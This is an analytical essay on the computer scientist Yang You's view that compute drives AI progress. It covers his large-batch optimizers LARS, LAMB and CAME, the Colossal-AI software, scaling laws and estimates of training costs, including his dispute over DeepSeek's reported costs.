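# Yang You on compute as the main driver of AI progress

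## Who Yang You is and what Yang You says about compute

Yang You is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and the founder of HPC-AI Tech, known in Chinese as Luchen Technology (潞晨科技). He studies how to train large AI models quickly on many chips at once. He attributes AI progress mainly to compute, the amount of calculation that developers spend on training or running a model. He expects AI to keep improving as long as engineers get more useful work out of their hardware and researchers keep finding ways to turn extra computation into extra capability. Forecasters care whether he is right, partly because chips and data centres are much easier to count than ideas.

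According to his curriculum vitae, Yang You finished a master's degree at Tsinghua University in 2015, spent the next five years on a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined NUS in August 2020. His adviser at Berkeley was James Demmel, a former chair of the computer science division. Since January 2021 You has been a Presidential Young Professor at NUS, a tenure-track post for early-career researchers. NUS credits his teams with speed records for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 2017 and for training BERT, a Google language model, in 2019.

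The problem behind both records was idle hardware. Yang You wrote in *Fast and Accurate Machine Learning on Distributed Systems and Supercomputers* (2020) that some supercomputers in 2017 could carry out 200 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁷) arithmetic operations per second, but that researchers could not make full use of even 1% of that power to train a state-of-the-art model. A supercomputer reaches its peak speed only when a great many processors work in parallel, and the training methods of the time lost accuracy when researchers spread the work that widely. Much of what he has said about compute since then starts from this gap between a machine's peak speed and the speed achieved in training.

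He founded HPC-AI Tech in August 2021. Its best-known product is Colossal-AI, open-source software that divides the training of a model among many processors. HPC-AI Tech (2024) announced a $50 million funding round that September, and the curriculum vitae puts the total raised at $70 million. In early 2025, the Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported the company's 2024 revenue as 77 million yuan. According to its *About us* page, HPC-AI Tech sells faster training and inference at a much lower cost. Yang You therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that training efficiency matters, which is a good reason to check the idea against other people's data.

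### Training one model on many chips

A neural network's parameters are a very long list of numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training adjusts them. The chips run a group of examples, called a batch, through the model and compare its outputs with the right answers. The loss is a single number that measures the error. The chips then calculate the gradient, which shows the direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. Each update is called a step, and a large training run takes many thousands of them.

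All of this breaks down into additions and multiplications. A single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and compute is usually measured in FLOP.

Training on one chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. The simplest way is to give every chip its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. With 1,024 examples and eight chips, each chip handles 128. Each chip computes a slightly different gradient, so the chips have to exchange and average their gradients before updating the parameters, or the copies would diverge. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, engineers split the network across chips, which requires still more communication between them.

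Arithmetic units are often idle while data travels. Utilisation is the share of a cluster's theoretical peak speed that a run achieves, and small changes in it are worth a lot of money. A cluster that goes from 20% to 40% utilisation finishes the same job in half the time, with the same chips and the same number of FLOP. One way to raise utilisation is to use larger batches, so that the chips process more examples between data exchanges.

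Training a model faster can make it less accurate. Yang You explained this to NUS News in *Teaching a computer to think like a human* (2022) by comparing the model to a child who has to read 1,000 books. The child can read 10 a day for 100 days or 100 a day for 10 days, but at 100 a day nobody can be sure that the child absorbs the right content. With his optimizers, LARS and LAMB, he tries to keep training fast without losing accuracy.

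All this concerns how quickly a cluster gets through a given amount of compute. Researchers study separately how much a model improves with more compute. They train a series of models of increasing size, record the loss each one reaches and fit a curve to the results. The fitted formula is called a scaling law, and a developer can use it to estimate the loss of a very large run before paying for it. People in the field also use "scaling" more loosely to mean making almost any ingredient of training bigger, such as the parameter count, the data or the length of the text that a model takes in at once.

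### What Yang You said between 2021 and 2025

Ming Min, a journalist at the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, already made half of the argument in 2021, around the time the company was founded. Ming Min wrote that adding hardware does not solve every problem, because past a certain number of machines, adding more brings no further gain in efficiency, and smaller firms can't afford such clusters anyway. Those are mostly the journalist's words, and the article was favorable enough that one of the company's investors reposted it. But Ming Min also attributed to Yang You's team the finding that, with the hardware fixed, energy use comes mainly from moving data between servers, between processors inside a server, or to and from disk. If so, software that moves less data would save energy without doing less calculation.

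In April 2022 Yang You told NUS News that "the future of computing is distributed". Yang You's tutorials over the next two years had titles on similar themes, from *How to Use Large AI Models at Low Costs* in November 2022 to *Contributing to an Efficient and Democratized Large Model Era* in December 2023. In *Navigating the Landscape of Enormous AI Model Training*, an abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, Yang You wrote that large models had outpaced advances in hardware. Yang You then asked how developers can cut the cost of training and inference and fit larger models into limited resources, assuming without arguing for it that people will want larger models.

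The other half of the argument, about turning compute into capability, first appears in notes from June 2024 by a participant in a session with Yang You (chzhyang, 2024, *MiraclePlus:OpenSora*). The participant's takeaways included that video generation had not yet found its best scaling path, and that once the designs of language models converge, little room remains for making inference more efficient. Because these are one attendee's notes on a discussion, it isn't clear how much of them is Yang You's own opinion. In March 2025 he gave a talk at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia on training a commercial-level video model for $200,000.

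By then Yang You was publicly disputing the claim by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that training its model took only $5.58 million. According to unwire.hk (2025), he objected that this was the price of a single experiment and that developing such a model might take dozens. This matters for anyone who treats compute as the driver of progress. If he is right, the compute behind a new capability includes all the trial runs, and the cost of the last run is a poor guide to what a competitor would need to spend to match it. His figure of "dozens" was a rough estimate, however, and the coverage gave no breakdown for it.

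His estimate of the cost of serving DeepSeek's R1 model to users has held up less well. He estimated that a provider generating 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day would earn 48 million yuan a month and pay 450 million for about 4,000 machines fitted with Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek then published a theoretical income of $562,000 a day against costs of $87,000, a margin of 545%, assuming chips cost $2 an hour. Those costs correspond to roughly 1,800 chips. Yang You's provider would need 4,000 whole machines, which normally hold eight chips each, to earn less than half as much. The two calculations are not directly comparable. He replied that DeepSeek's assumed fully occupied machines, whereas a stable commercial service has to hold five times as much compute in reserve. But that reserve accounts for only a small part of the gap. The rest is probably because DeepSeek's engineers got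 far more tokens out of each chip than he had assumed, which weakens his estimate but supports his general point about efficiency.

HPC-AI Tech had meanwhile been selling access to DeepSeek's models itself. TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025) reports that the company announced on 1 March 2025 that it would stop within a week, the first to do so, and that insiders attributed the decision to high operating costs. Unwire.hk reported that Yang You deleted his criticism and apologised after a wave of online attacks from DeepSeek's supporters.

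### The Beijing talk of June 2026

Yang You made both points together on 12 June 2026, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Sina Finance's report from the same day, *潞晨科技尤洋：AI算力面临通信与内存两大瓶颈，长期需不断寻找scaling新方向* (2026), is based on live shorthand notes that Yang You did not review, so its exact wording may not be reliable.

The first of the three challenges he described is communication, which he expects to become the core bottleneck of AI clusters. A single chip has limited power, and even Nvidia relies on clusters of hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of chips. The problem may be worse for Chinese chips, presumably because they are weaker and developers need more of them for the same job. He thinks better chips won't solve it, because communication overhead is also rising and each chip will look weaker relative to the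 cluster around it. His remedy is to use very large batches, which reduce the number of steps and therefore the rounds of communication.

The second is memory, especially high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that manufacturers package with an AI chip. He said that supply was tight worldwide and that customers had already booked the leading makers' whole output for the year. He wants optimizers that use less memory, such as his group's CAME.

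The third challenge is to identify the "third driver" of growth in intelligence once models have 10 trillion parameters and can take in sequences of two or three million tokens. His answer was to continue scaling. He seems to count parameters and sequence length as the first two drivers. If so, "continue scaling" has to mean finding something else to scale. This reading fits his summary, in which he said that the field must keep looking for directions in which to scale if intelligence is to keep growing in the long run, particularly in models that handle images and video as well as text.

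He closed by saying that the challenges of communication and memory are mostly about making compute more efficient, while the third challenge is about turning compute into real intelligence more efficiently. He also predicted that competition in AI over the next three to five years will be more like a contest of infrastructure and of whole systems, from the chips up. He gave no numbers with this prediction and no way to tell whether it has come true.

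### Does compute determine progress?

Some of the June talk comes close to a strong version of the case for compute, in which the amount of compute determines how capable AI becomes and everything else matters little. Two of the talk's three challenges are about getting more calculation out of hardware, and the answer to the third is scaling.

The closing distinction is hard to reconcile with it, however. If compute can turn into intelligence with varying efficiency, two laboratories with equal compute can end up with different models, and something besides compute has to explain the difference. When asked, in effect, how intelligence would keep growing, Yang You said that an important task for the next three years is to improve algorithms and systems together, which is a claim about methods. He does not say in any of these statements that methods stop mattering once the amount of compute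 is known.

Seven weeks later he gave an answer that is further from the strong version. Guancha, a Chinese news site, interviewed him at the World AI Conference and published the conversation on 31 July 2026; it also appeared as NetEase's *对话潞晨科技创始人* (2026). Asked how his company, HPC-AI Tech, differs from Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, Yang You said that Zhipu supplies the "brain" and HPC-AI Tech supplies the "operating system" and the "engine" that train and run it. He said that model companies set the upper limit of intelligence, and system companies decide whether it can run at a reasonable cost. Taken literally, this means that the people who make hardware efficient don't affect how capable the best models are.

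He was answering a question about market position, and as a founder who would like model companies as customers, he may have been generous to them. He told Guancha in the same interview that there is still a lot of room to speed up both training and inference, and in training at least, speed is hard to separate from capability. A developer with a fixed budget who doubles the utilisation of a cluster can put twice the compute into the next model. If the scaling laws hold, that model will have a lower loss, so the system company will also have helped raise the ceiling.

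## Getting more from a cluster: large batches and memory-saving optimizers

Yang You became known for raising utilisation by training with far larger batches than researchers normally used. Batch size matters because no chip can start the next batch until all the chips have exchanged and averaged their gradients. Faster chips have to wait for the slowest one, and all of them have to wait for the network.

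A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so the amount of data in each exchange depends on the model and not on the batch. It is about 25 million numbers for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and about 300 million for the large version of BERT. What a developer can easily change is how often the exchange happens:

number of steps = total examples processed ÷ batch size

A BERT run that processes 512 million examples takes 1,000,000 steps with a batch size of 512 and 15,625 steps with a batch size of 32,768. The chips do the same arithmetic on the examples in both cases, but they exchange gradients 1/64 as often with the larger batch.

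### Why large batches used to fail

Fewer steps also mean fewer chances to correct the parameters. The obvious fix is to make each step bigger by raising the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient in every update, in proportion to the batch size.

Yang You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, tried this on AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. Accuracy was about 58% with a batch of 512, 53.1% with 4,096 and 44.8% with 8,192. They couldn't raise the learning rate as far as the rule required. The rule set it at 0.08 for the batch of 4,096, but training failed at 0.07, with accuracy of 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

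They traced the problem to differences between layers. After one training step on a variant of AlexNet, they divided the overall size of each layer's weights by the size of its gradient. The ratio was 5.76 in the first layer and 1,345 in one of the last. A learning rate that changes that late layer's weights by 1% would therefore change the first layer's weights by more than twice their size.

Their optimizer, LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), gives every layer its own learning rate. Leaving out some refinements, the rule is:

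new w = w − γ · η · (‖w‖ ÷ ‖g‖) · g

Here w is the layer's weights, g is its gradient, γ is the learning rate of the whole model and η is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. The double bars mean the size of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Engineers call ‖w‖ ÷ ‖g‖ the trust ratio. The size of the gradient cancels out, so each step moves a layer's weights in the direction of the gradient by a fixed fraction of the weights' size, which is 1% when γ is 10.

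With LARS, AlexNet recovered to 58.2% accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, and ResNet-50 lost only 0.7 percentage points when the batch size grew from 256 to 32,768. But LARS diverged on BERT at that batch size, which led Yang You to a second optimizer, LAMB.

LAMB applies the same idea to Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It divides m by the square root of v, so that parameters with consistently large gradients don't get huge updates. LAMB then rescales the result layer by layer:

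m = 0.9 · (old m) + 0.1 · g

v = 0.999 · (old v) + 0.001 · g²

u = m ÷ √v + λw

new w = w − γ · (‖w‖ ÷ ‖u‖) · u

The λw term is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step. The full rule also corrects m and v for having started at zero, and can limit ‖w‖ to a fixed range.

### What the BERT record saved

Yang You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, trained BERT-Large on TPUs, Google's AI chips. They measured quality by F1 score on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. All the runs went through the data the same number of times. The chip-hours in this table are the number of chips multiplied by the hours.

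| Optimizer | Batch size | Steps | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 81.4 hours | 1,302 | 90.4 |
| LAMB | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 82.8 hours | 1,325 | 91.8 |
| LAMB | 4,096 | 125,000 | 128 | 11.6 hours | 1,480 | 91.1 |
| LAMB | 32,768 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 101 minutes | 1,727 | 91.5 |
| LAMB | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 1,024 | 76 minutes | 1,300 | 90.6 |

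Cutting training time from three days to 76 minutes saved almost no computation. The old recipe used 1,302 chip-hours and the record run used 1,300, because Yang You used 64 times as many chips and finished 64 times faster. The speed is still very useful to a researcher who wants to test an idea quickly, but it doesn't make the model any cheaper to train.

The last two rows are better evidence for his argument about communication. Both runs used 1,024 chips and the same data, but the run with larger batches took a quarter less time. Spreading the job over so many chips had added about 400 chip-hours, which the researchers attributed to moving gradients between chips, and larger batches eliminated that increase. Some of the gain may have come from giving each chip more work at once. The F1 score dropped by almost a point, though it stayed slightly above the original recipe's.

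They also found that doubling the batch again to 131,072 in the first stage, where the text sequences are short, brought no further speedup. In the second stage, where the sequences are longer, the chips ran out of memory above 32,768.

Press reports gave a misleading impression of the record. Ming Min wrote in 2021 that LAMB was 72 times faster than Adam according to Nvidia's official GitHub page, and cnyes later reported that Nvidia had certified it as 17 times faster than the best alternative in the industry. Nvidia's *BERT for PyTorch* does give a speedup of "up to 72x" over Adam for LAMB on as many as 1,024 GPUs, and its *BERT for TensorFlow1* gives 17x for the same comparison. In both, LAMB uses batches of 65,536 and 32,768, while Adam uses 256. Neither document gives the number of GPUs in the Adam run, so readers can't calculate the speedup per GPU from them.

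In the same two documents, LAMB's less frequent updates give much smaller gains, 15% in the first and 27% on a single machine in the second. In Nvidia's own benchmarks, using 32 times as many GPUs (256 instead of 8) at a constant total batch of 65,536 made BERT training about 30 times faster. Most of the speed comes from the added chips, which large batches make it possible to use efficiently.

Nvidia's *Pretraining BERT with Layer-wise Adaptive Learning Rates* notes that its LAMB runs needed twice as many training examples as the BERT paper's Adam run to reach similar accuracy. Nvidia's engineers didn't check whether a different training recipe would have needed fewer.

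### How far can batches grow?

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Quadrupling the batch halves the random error in that estimate, which helps a lot while the error is large. Once the error is small, more examples barely change the direction of the update, and most of the extra computation is wasted. The critical batch size is roughly where this waste begins. Doubling a batch below that size halves the number of steps the model needs, but with batches above it, the model needs more data to reach the same quality.

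*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) predicts this point, to within an order of magnitude, from how noisy the gradients are. It found critical sizes ranging from 20 examples for a small image model to over 10 million. For language models, where researchers usually count batches in tokens, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues:

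critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

This gives a critical batch size of about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. Bigger training runs can therefore use bigger batches, which supports Yang You's case. But the batch grows more slowly than the data, so at the critical size the second run still takes about 37,000 steps, compared with about 2,600 for the first. Larger batches slow the growth in the number of exchanges but don't stop it.

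I would treat the formula as a rough guide. For 10.4 billion tokens it gives 1.2 million, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that, with that much data, the best losses at every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens were within 0.004 of each other. The model and the optimizer probably both affect the limit.

### Did the record need LAMB?

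According to the LAMB paper, Adam with weight decay scored 88.1 at a batch size of 16,384, short of the 90.4 target. In the mixed-batch run, it gave no reasonable result even after extensive tuning.

Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) got a very different result in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*. With careful tuning, Adam scored 91.58 at a batch size of 32,768, against 91.48 for LAMB in the same number of steps. On the schedule used for the 76-minute record, Adam scored 91.04 and LAMB 90.58. On ResNet-50, they matched LARS with Nesterov momentum, a method from 1983, and both reached a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs each.

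They found two likely reasons why Adam had done badly before. The BERT code that supplied the earlier Adam baseline did not correct for averages that start at zero, and its learning rate jumped partway through training. More than 3,000 copies of that code on GitHub had the same learning-rate jump.

LAMB's defenders could still argue that it is easier to use, because Yang You's team adjusted only the learning rate, by a fixed rule, whereas Nado and colleagues searched over several settings. Nado and colleagues did not claim to have settled which optimizer is easiest to tune. But they also found that LAMB did no better than Adam on ResNet-50 with more steps and a simpler learning-rate schedule. Accuracy fell to 27.3% when they applied LAMB to every parameter, and they had to exempt certain small groups of parameters to bring it back to 76.3%.

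I think this is fairly damaging to LAMB as an invention, but much less so to Yang You's wider point. It means an ordinary optimizer can also train with enormous batches, so the efficiency gain is real and doesn't depend on his algorithm.

The choice of optimizer may still matter at the largest batch sizes. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared Adam and four newer optimizers on a small language model, tuning each one at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million, Shampoo had the lowest loss, with Muon only 0.0037 behind and SOAP third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. They didn't test LAMB.

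Their results also cast doubt on fixed rules for adjusting an optimizer to a larger batch. They tried 216 rules for Muon, and the best one changed with the batch size. At 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the best rule raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Yang You's team had done for LAMB. At 1 million tokens and above, leaving the learning rate alone and increasing the weight decay worked better. A developer who wants bigger batches should expect to do some extra tuning runs.

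It may still be possible to push the limit further. When Dang and colleagues made the batch 16 times larger partway through training, the loss got worse. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 directions where the loss curves most sharply, out of about 85 million in which the parameters could move. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the damage for most of training. The model was small and the benefit disappeared near the end of training, but the result suggests that a few directions cause much of the damage.

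### Saving memory with CAME

A chip's fast memory, HBM, has to hold the parameters, the gradients, the optimizer's averages and the intermediate results for the examples being processed. Adam's two averages take up twice as much room as the parameters if all the numbers have the same precision.

Adafactor, an optimizer that Shazeer and Stern introduced in 2018, shrinks the second average. For a weight matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, Adam stores a table of 16.8 million averaged squares. Adafactor stores only the sum of each row and the sum of each column, 8,192 numbers in all, and estimates any entry like this:

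entry ≈ (sum of its row × sum of its column) ÷ sum of the whole table

The formula can give wrong values. For example, if a table has 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 0 in the second, the rows add up to 3 and 3, the columns to 4 and 2, and the total is 6. The formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 6 = 2 for the top-left entry, which is actually 1, and 3 × 2 ÷ 6 = 1 for the bottom-right entry, which is actually 0. Errors like these make some updates too small and others too large.

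In *CAME* (2023), Luo, Ren, Yang You and colleagues tried to compensate for the errors. CAME starts from Adafactor's update and keeps a running average of it. At each step, it measures how far the new update is from that average, and takes a larger step where the two agree and a smaller one where they disagree. Tracking the disagreement requires another table, which CAME also compresses into row and column sums.

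On BERT-Large, with one example per batch, Adam used 8.24 GB per GPU, Adafactor 7.00 GB and CAME 7.07 GB. CAME therefore used 1.17 GB less than Adam, a saving of about 14%. This is roughly what one would expect, because Adam stores two averages in full and CAME stores only one, and each takes 1.36 GB for 340 million parameters at four bytes each. The percentage would be smaller with more examples in memory. Counting only the optimizer's own memory, CAME saved 47% on a version of BERT with 4 billion parameters.

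At a batch size of 32,768, the model guessed 68.0% of hidden words correctly with CAME and 61.9% with Adafactor after the same number of steps. CAME also beat Adam in BERT training, but did slightly worse than LAMB at the large batch size. The BERT models are small by current standards. In his June talk, Yang You was thinking about models with 10 trillion parameters, about 30,000 times as many as BERT-Large. At that scale, one of Adam's tables would take 40 terabytes, enough to fill 500 GPUs with 80 GB each. The saving could therefore matter a great deal if CAME still worked as well, though the BERT experiments can't show whether it would.

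### Splitting the model with Colossal-AI

No optimizer will fit a model of that size on one chip. *Colossal-AI* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2021) describes HPC-AI Tech's software for dividing the work among chips, which combines several methods. Data parallelism gives each chip a copy of the model and different examples. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and the examples pass from one chip to the next. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer's matrices across several chips, and sequence parallelism splits a long input across them. The paper reports training up to 2.76 times faster than with a baseline system, though this figure comes from the company's own team.

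Colossal-AI can also divide the optimizer's tables among the chips, so each chip doesn't have to store a full copy. This makes CAME somewhat less valuable on a big cluster, because the 40 terabytes spread over 10,000 chips come to 4 GB per chip. But the chips usually have to exchange more data when the tables are split, so saving memory this way may make the communication problem worse.

### Why weaker chips make it harder

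Yang You thinks large batches matter most when each chip is weak and the cluster is large, and are therefore especially useful for Chinese chips. Suppose a developer replaces 1,024 chips with 2,048 that are half as fast. With a batch of 65,536, each chip handles 32 examples instead of 64 and takes just as long, but twice as many chips have to exchange results. Doubling the batch would return each chip to 64 examples and halve the number of exchanges needed to process the same data.

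The argument makes sense, but large batches help only up to a critical size, which depends mainly on the model, the data and the optimizer, so weaker chips don't raise it. A developer with weaker chips has the same maximum batch but more chips to coordinate, which is harder on a slow network. Li, Awan and colleagues found in *1-bit LAMB* that neither large batches nor gradient compression was enough on its own to solve the communication problem, especially on slow networks.

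In the July interview that NetEase republished, Yang You said that no single type of chip can meet China's demand, so operators have to combine different ones. The slowest chips or connections in a mixed cluster can slow down the whole cluster.

His argument about memory is less specific to China, since HBM is scarce worldwide. According to Sina Finance, he called fitting more HBM into a limited space one of Nvidia's most important innovations of the past five years. He also said, however, that developers using Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips have to do a lot of work to get accurate results, and that better optimizers or lower-precision arithmetic could improve both speed and accuracy. Lower precision also saves memory, since each number takes fewer bytes.

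He gave no figures in the talk for how much time Chinese clusters lose to communication. In the interview he said Chinese chips offer more room for improvement because their software is less mature. If that is the main reason, much of that extra room should disappear as the software catches up, but the overhead of coordinating a larger number of weaker chips will remain.

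## Scaling laws and the cost of training

Yang You's third challenge is to find what will make models more intelligent once they reach 10 trillion parameters and sequences of two or three million tokens. Even a cluster with plenty of memory and no time lost to communication would leave this question open.

His answer is to keep scaling in new directions, but in Sina Finance's report of the talk, he names no particular direction, no amount of compute and no test that would show whether a direction had worked. He also doesn't say whether the 10 trillion parameters include idle ones. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network picks a few blocks of parameters for each token and skips the rest. The active parameters can be as few as a twentieth of the total, so training can cost far less than if all of them were used.

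### From parameters and data to loss

The usual scaling law, which Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, takes as a starting point, is:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other constants to the results of smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Everything above E is the reducible loss. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term and more data shrinks only the last one, so a developer who scales only one soon gets very little for the money.

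The compute comes from simple counting. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through the model, which makes two FLOPs. Calculating the gradients takes about four more. Training therefore needs about six FLOPs per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a mixture of experts, N means the active parameters. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters, all of them active, needs 200 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. If only a twentieth of the parameters are active, training on the same data takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

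The rule ignores the compute used by attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. With ordinary attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, so at two or three million tokens they could easily take more compute than everything else. Two or three minutes of video can reach that length. In *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), a paper on HPC-AI Tech's open-source video model, five seconds of video at 768 by 768 pixels comes to about 76,000 tokens. The team also found that training at this resolution was 40 times slower than at 256 by 256, although each frame had only nine times as many pixels.

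The team tried a stronger compressor that cut the 76,000 tokens to 19,000. The video model they adapted to it did worse than the original, partly because they didn't have enough compute to finish training properly.

### What later fits changed

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling-law fits for language models in 2020. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated some of the curves and explained that the DeepMind fit had a mistake in its key parameters.

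According to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, OpenAI used scaling laws to accurately predict GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Later work changed the recommended ratio of data to parameters more than the general shape of the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model for a given training budget, but a popular model may now answer billions of requests a day, so training a smaller model for longer can save money by lowering the cost of each request. Google trained Gemma-2-9B on about 889 tokens per parameter, 44 times the rule of thumb. In 2025, Roberts and colleagues found that the best ratio also depends on the task, with memorisation favouring more parameters and reasoning favouring more data.

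### Tang Jie's case against counting parameters

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, drew on this history in a post on X on 19 August 2026. He opened by arguing that a model's parameter count "isn't a question that can be answered on its own", and Wolf (2026) reposted this opening with praise. According to Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), in *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law*, Tang called the race to a trillion parameters a detour that the whole field took.

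Tang argued that a model's total number of parameters determines how many facts and rare details it can hold, while its active parameters and the effective depth of the calculation on each pass determine how long a chain of reasoning it can sustain. He cited another result from Roberts and colleagues, who found that with the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, adding total parameters made reasoning worse, while activating more experts steadily improved it. His example was finding a security flaw, which may take twenty linked steps of reasoning that a model won't necessarily manage just because it has memorised more known flaws.

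His own evidence was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion total parameters and 40 billion active. Zhipu added a month of training on long tasks, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The model's score on the AA index, a composite of AI tests, rose from 53 to 60.

This is good evidence that parameter counts miss something important, but weaker evidence that FLOPs are the right measure. The extra month used extra compute, but Zhang gives no figure for it, and the new tasks may have mattered just as much. Tang also had a reason to make the argument, because critics had asked why Zhipu hadn't trained a new base model.

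In an article it labels as AI-generated, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost summarized the post with the slogan that FLOPs are intelligence and parameters are knowledge. The wording may not be Tang's. One of the article's own examples seems to conflict with the slogan. With the same compute, Google's Switch-Base, a mixture of experts, scored 6.2 points higher than T5-Base, an ordinary model, on a trivia test, but 2.7 points lower on science questions that require several steps of reasoning. If FLOPs alone measured intelligence, the two should have reasoned about equally well.

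Tang's argument supports Yang You's view that the field needs other things to scale, but it also makes 10 trillion parameters look like a poor milestone. Tang said he chose extra training because it had the most room for improvement at the time, and that a larger base model was still under consideration.

### How much can efficiency buy?

Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Kaplan and colleagues found this exponent, but they applied it to the whole loss because their formula had no term for irreducible loss.

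| Change | Useful compute | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 30% to 45% | 1.5 times | 2% |
| Utilisation rises from 30% to 100% | 3.3 times | 6% |
| Ten times the compute | 10 times | 11% |
| A thousand times the compute | 1,000 times | 29% |

Raising a cluster's utilization from 30% to 45% would be a major achievement for an engineering team, but it would lower the loss much less than ten times the compute would. Even perfect utilization, which nobody can achieve, would lower the loss only about half as much as the tenfold increase.

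The percentages depend heavily on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants imply an exponent of about 0.15, which makes the tenfold increase worth 30% and the rise to 45% utilisation worth 6%. But with any exponent, matching one tenfold increase takes almost six 1.5-fold improvements, and a cluster at 45% utilisation has room for fewer than two more. Gains from utilisation are therefore limited, while large improvements in loss take orders of magnitude more compute.

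Even so, the rise from 30% to 45% cuts the cost of a given run by a third, or $300 million on a $900 million run.

Lu points out that efficiency covers much more than utilisation. It also includes the amount of calculation that developers get from each joule of energy, and improvements in chips, software and methods can multiply this again and again. If efficiency doubles b times a year on a constant energy budget, the share of the reducible loss that remains after t years is:

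(1 + (2^(b × t) − 1) ÷ (b × ln 2))^(−κ)

Here κ is the compute exponent, for which Lu uses 0.063. With no efficiency gains, ten years of accumulating compute would cut the reducible loss by 14%. The cut would be 25% if efficiency doubled every two years and 37% if it doubled every year.

Lu assumes that the doublings continue and offers no evidence about how long they can. Still, the distinction is useful for judging Yang You's proposals. Large batches mainly raise utilisation, which can't go above 100%. Designing chips, software and training methods together could produce gains for longer, though some of those gains run out too, because a developer can't keep halving the number of bits in each number forever.

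### The price of a training run

To turn FLOPs into money, a developer needs the chip's peak speed in FLOPs per second, the utilisation and the hourly price:

cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Nvidia's H200 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the model with 10 trillion active parameters would cost about $17 billion to train and take 100,000 chips nine and a half years. With a twentieth of the parameters active, the cost drops to about $830 million and the time to just under six months. These estimates exclude the extra compute needed for attention over very long sequences. Anyone training a model of this size soon will almost certainly make it a mixture of experts.

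Yang You's own company offers a much smaller case. The headline claim of *Open-Sora 2.0* is that the team trained a commercial-level video model for $200,000. They did it in three stages:

| Stage | Video clips | GPUs | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text and images to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 384 | $18,400 |
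| Text and images to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 1,536 | $73,700 |
| Total | | | 4,160 | $199,600 |

The run took 99,840 GPU-hours, which comes to about $200,000 at the team's assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H200. The team reported utilisation of up to 38% in the first two stages and about 36% in the third, which implies roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs for the whole run.

The team put the cost at a fifth to a tenth of that of comparable models, using public information to estimate what the others had spent. Better utilisation can't account for much of this, because the other developers' clusters would have had to run at less than 8% utilisation to explain even a fivefold difference. Most of the saving must come from needing less compute. The team filtered the videos for quality and did 63% of the training, measured in GPU-days, at low resolution. They also started from Flux,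 another developer's image model with 11 billion parameters, so their model could produce images before training on video began.

The $200,000 excludes the cost of training Flux, filtering and captioning the videos, and training the team's own compressors. It also excludes the side experiment with the stronger compressor, any trial runs, and salaries. The paper discloses that the figure covers a single full run. But Yang You had objected to DeepSeek's $5.58 million on the same grounds, and his objection applies equally to his own company's number.

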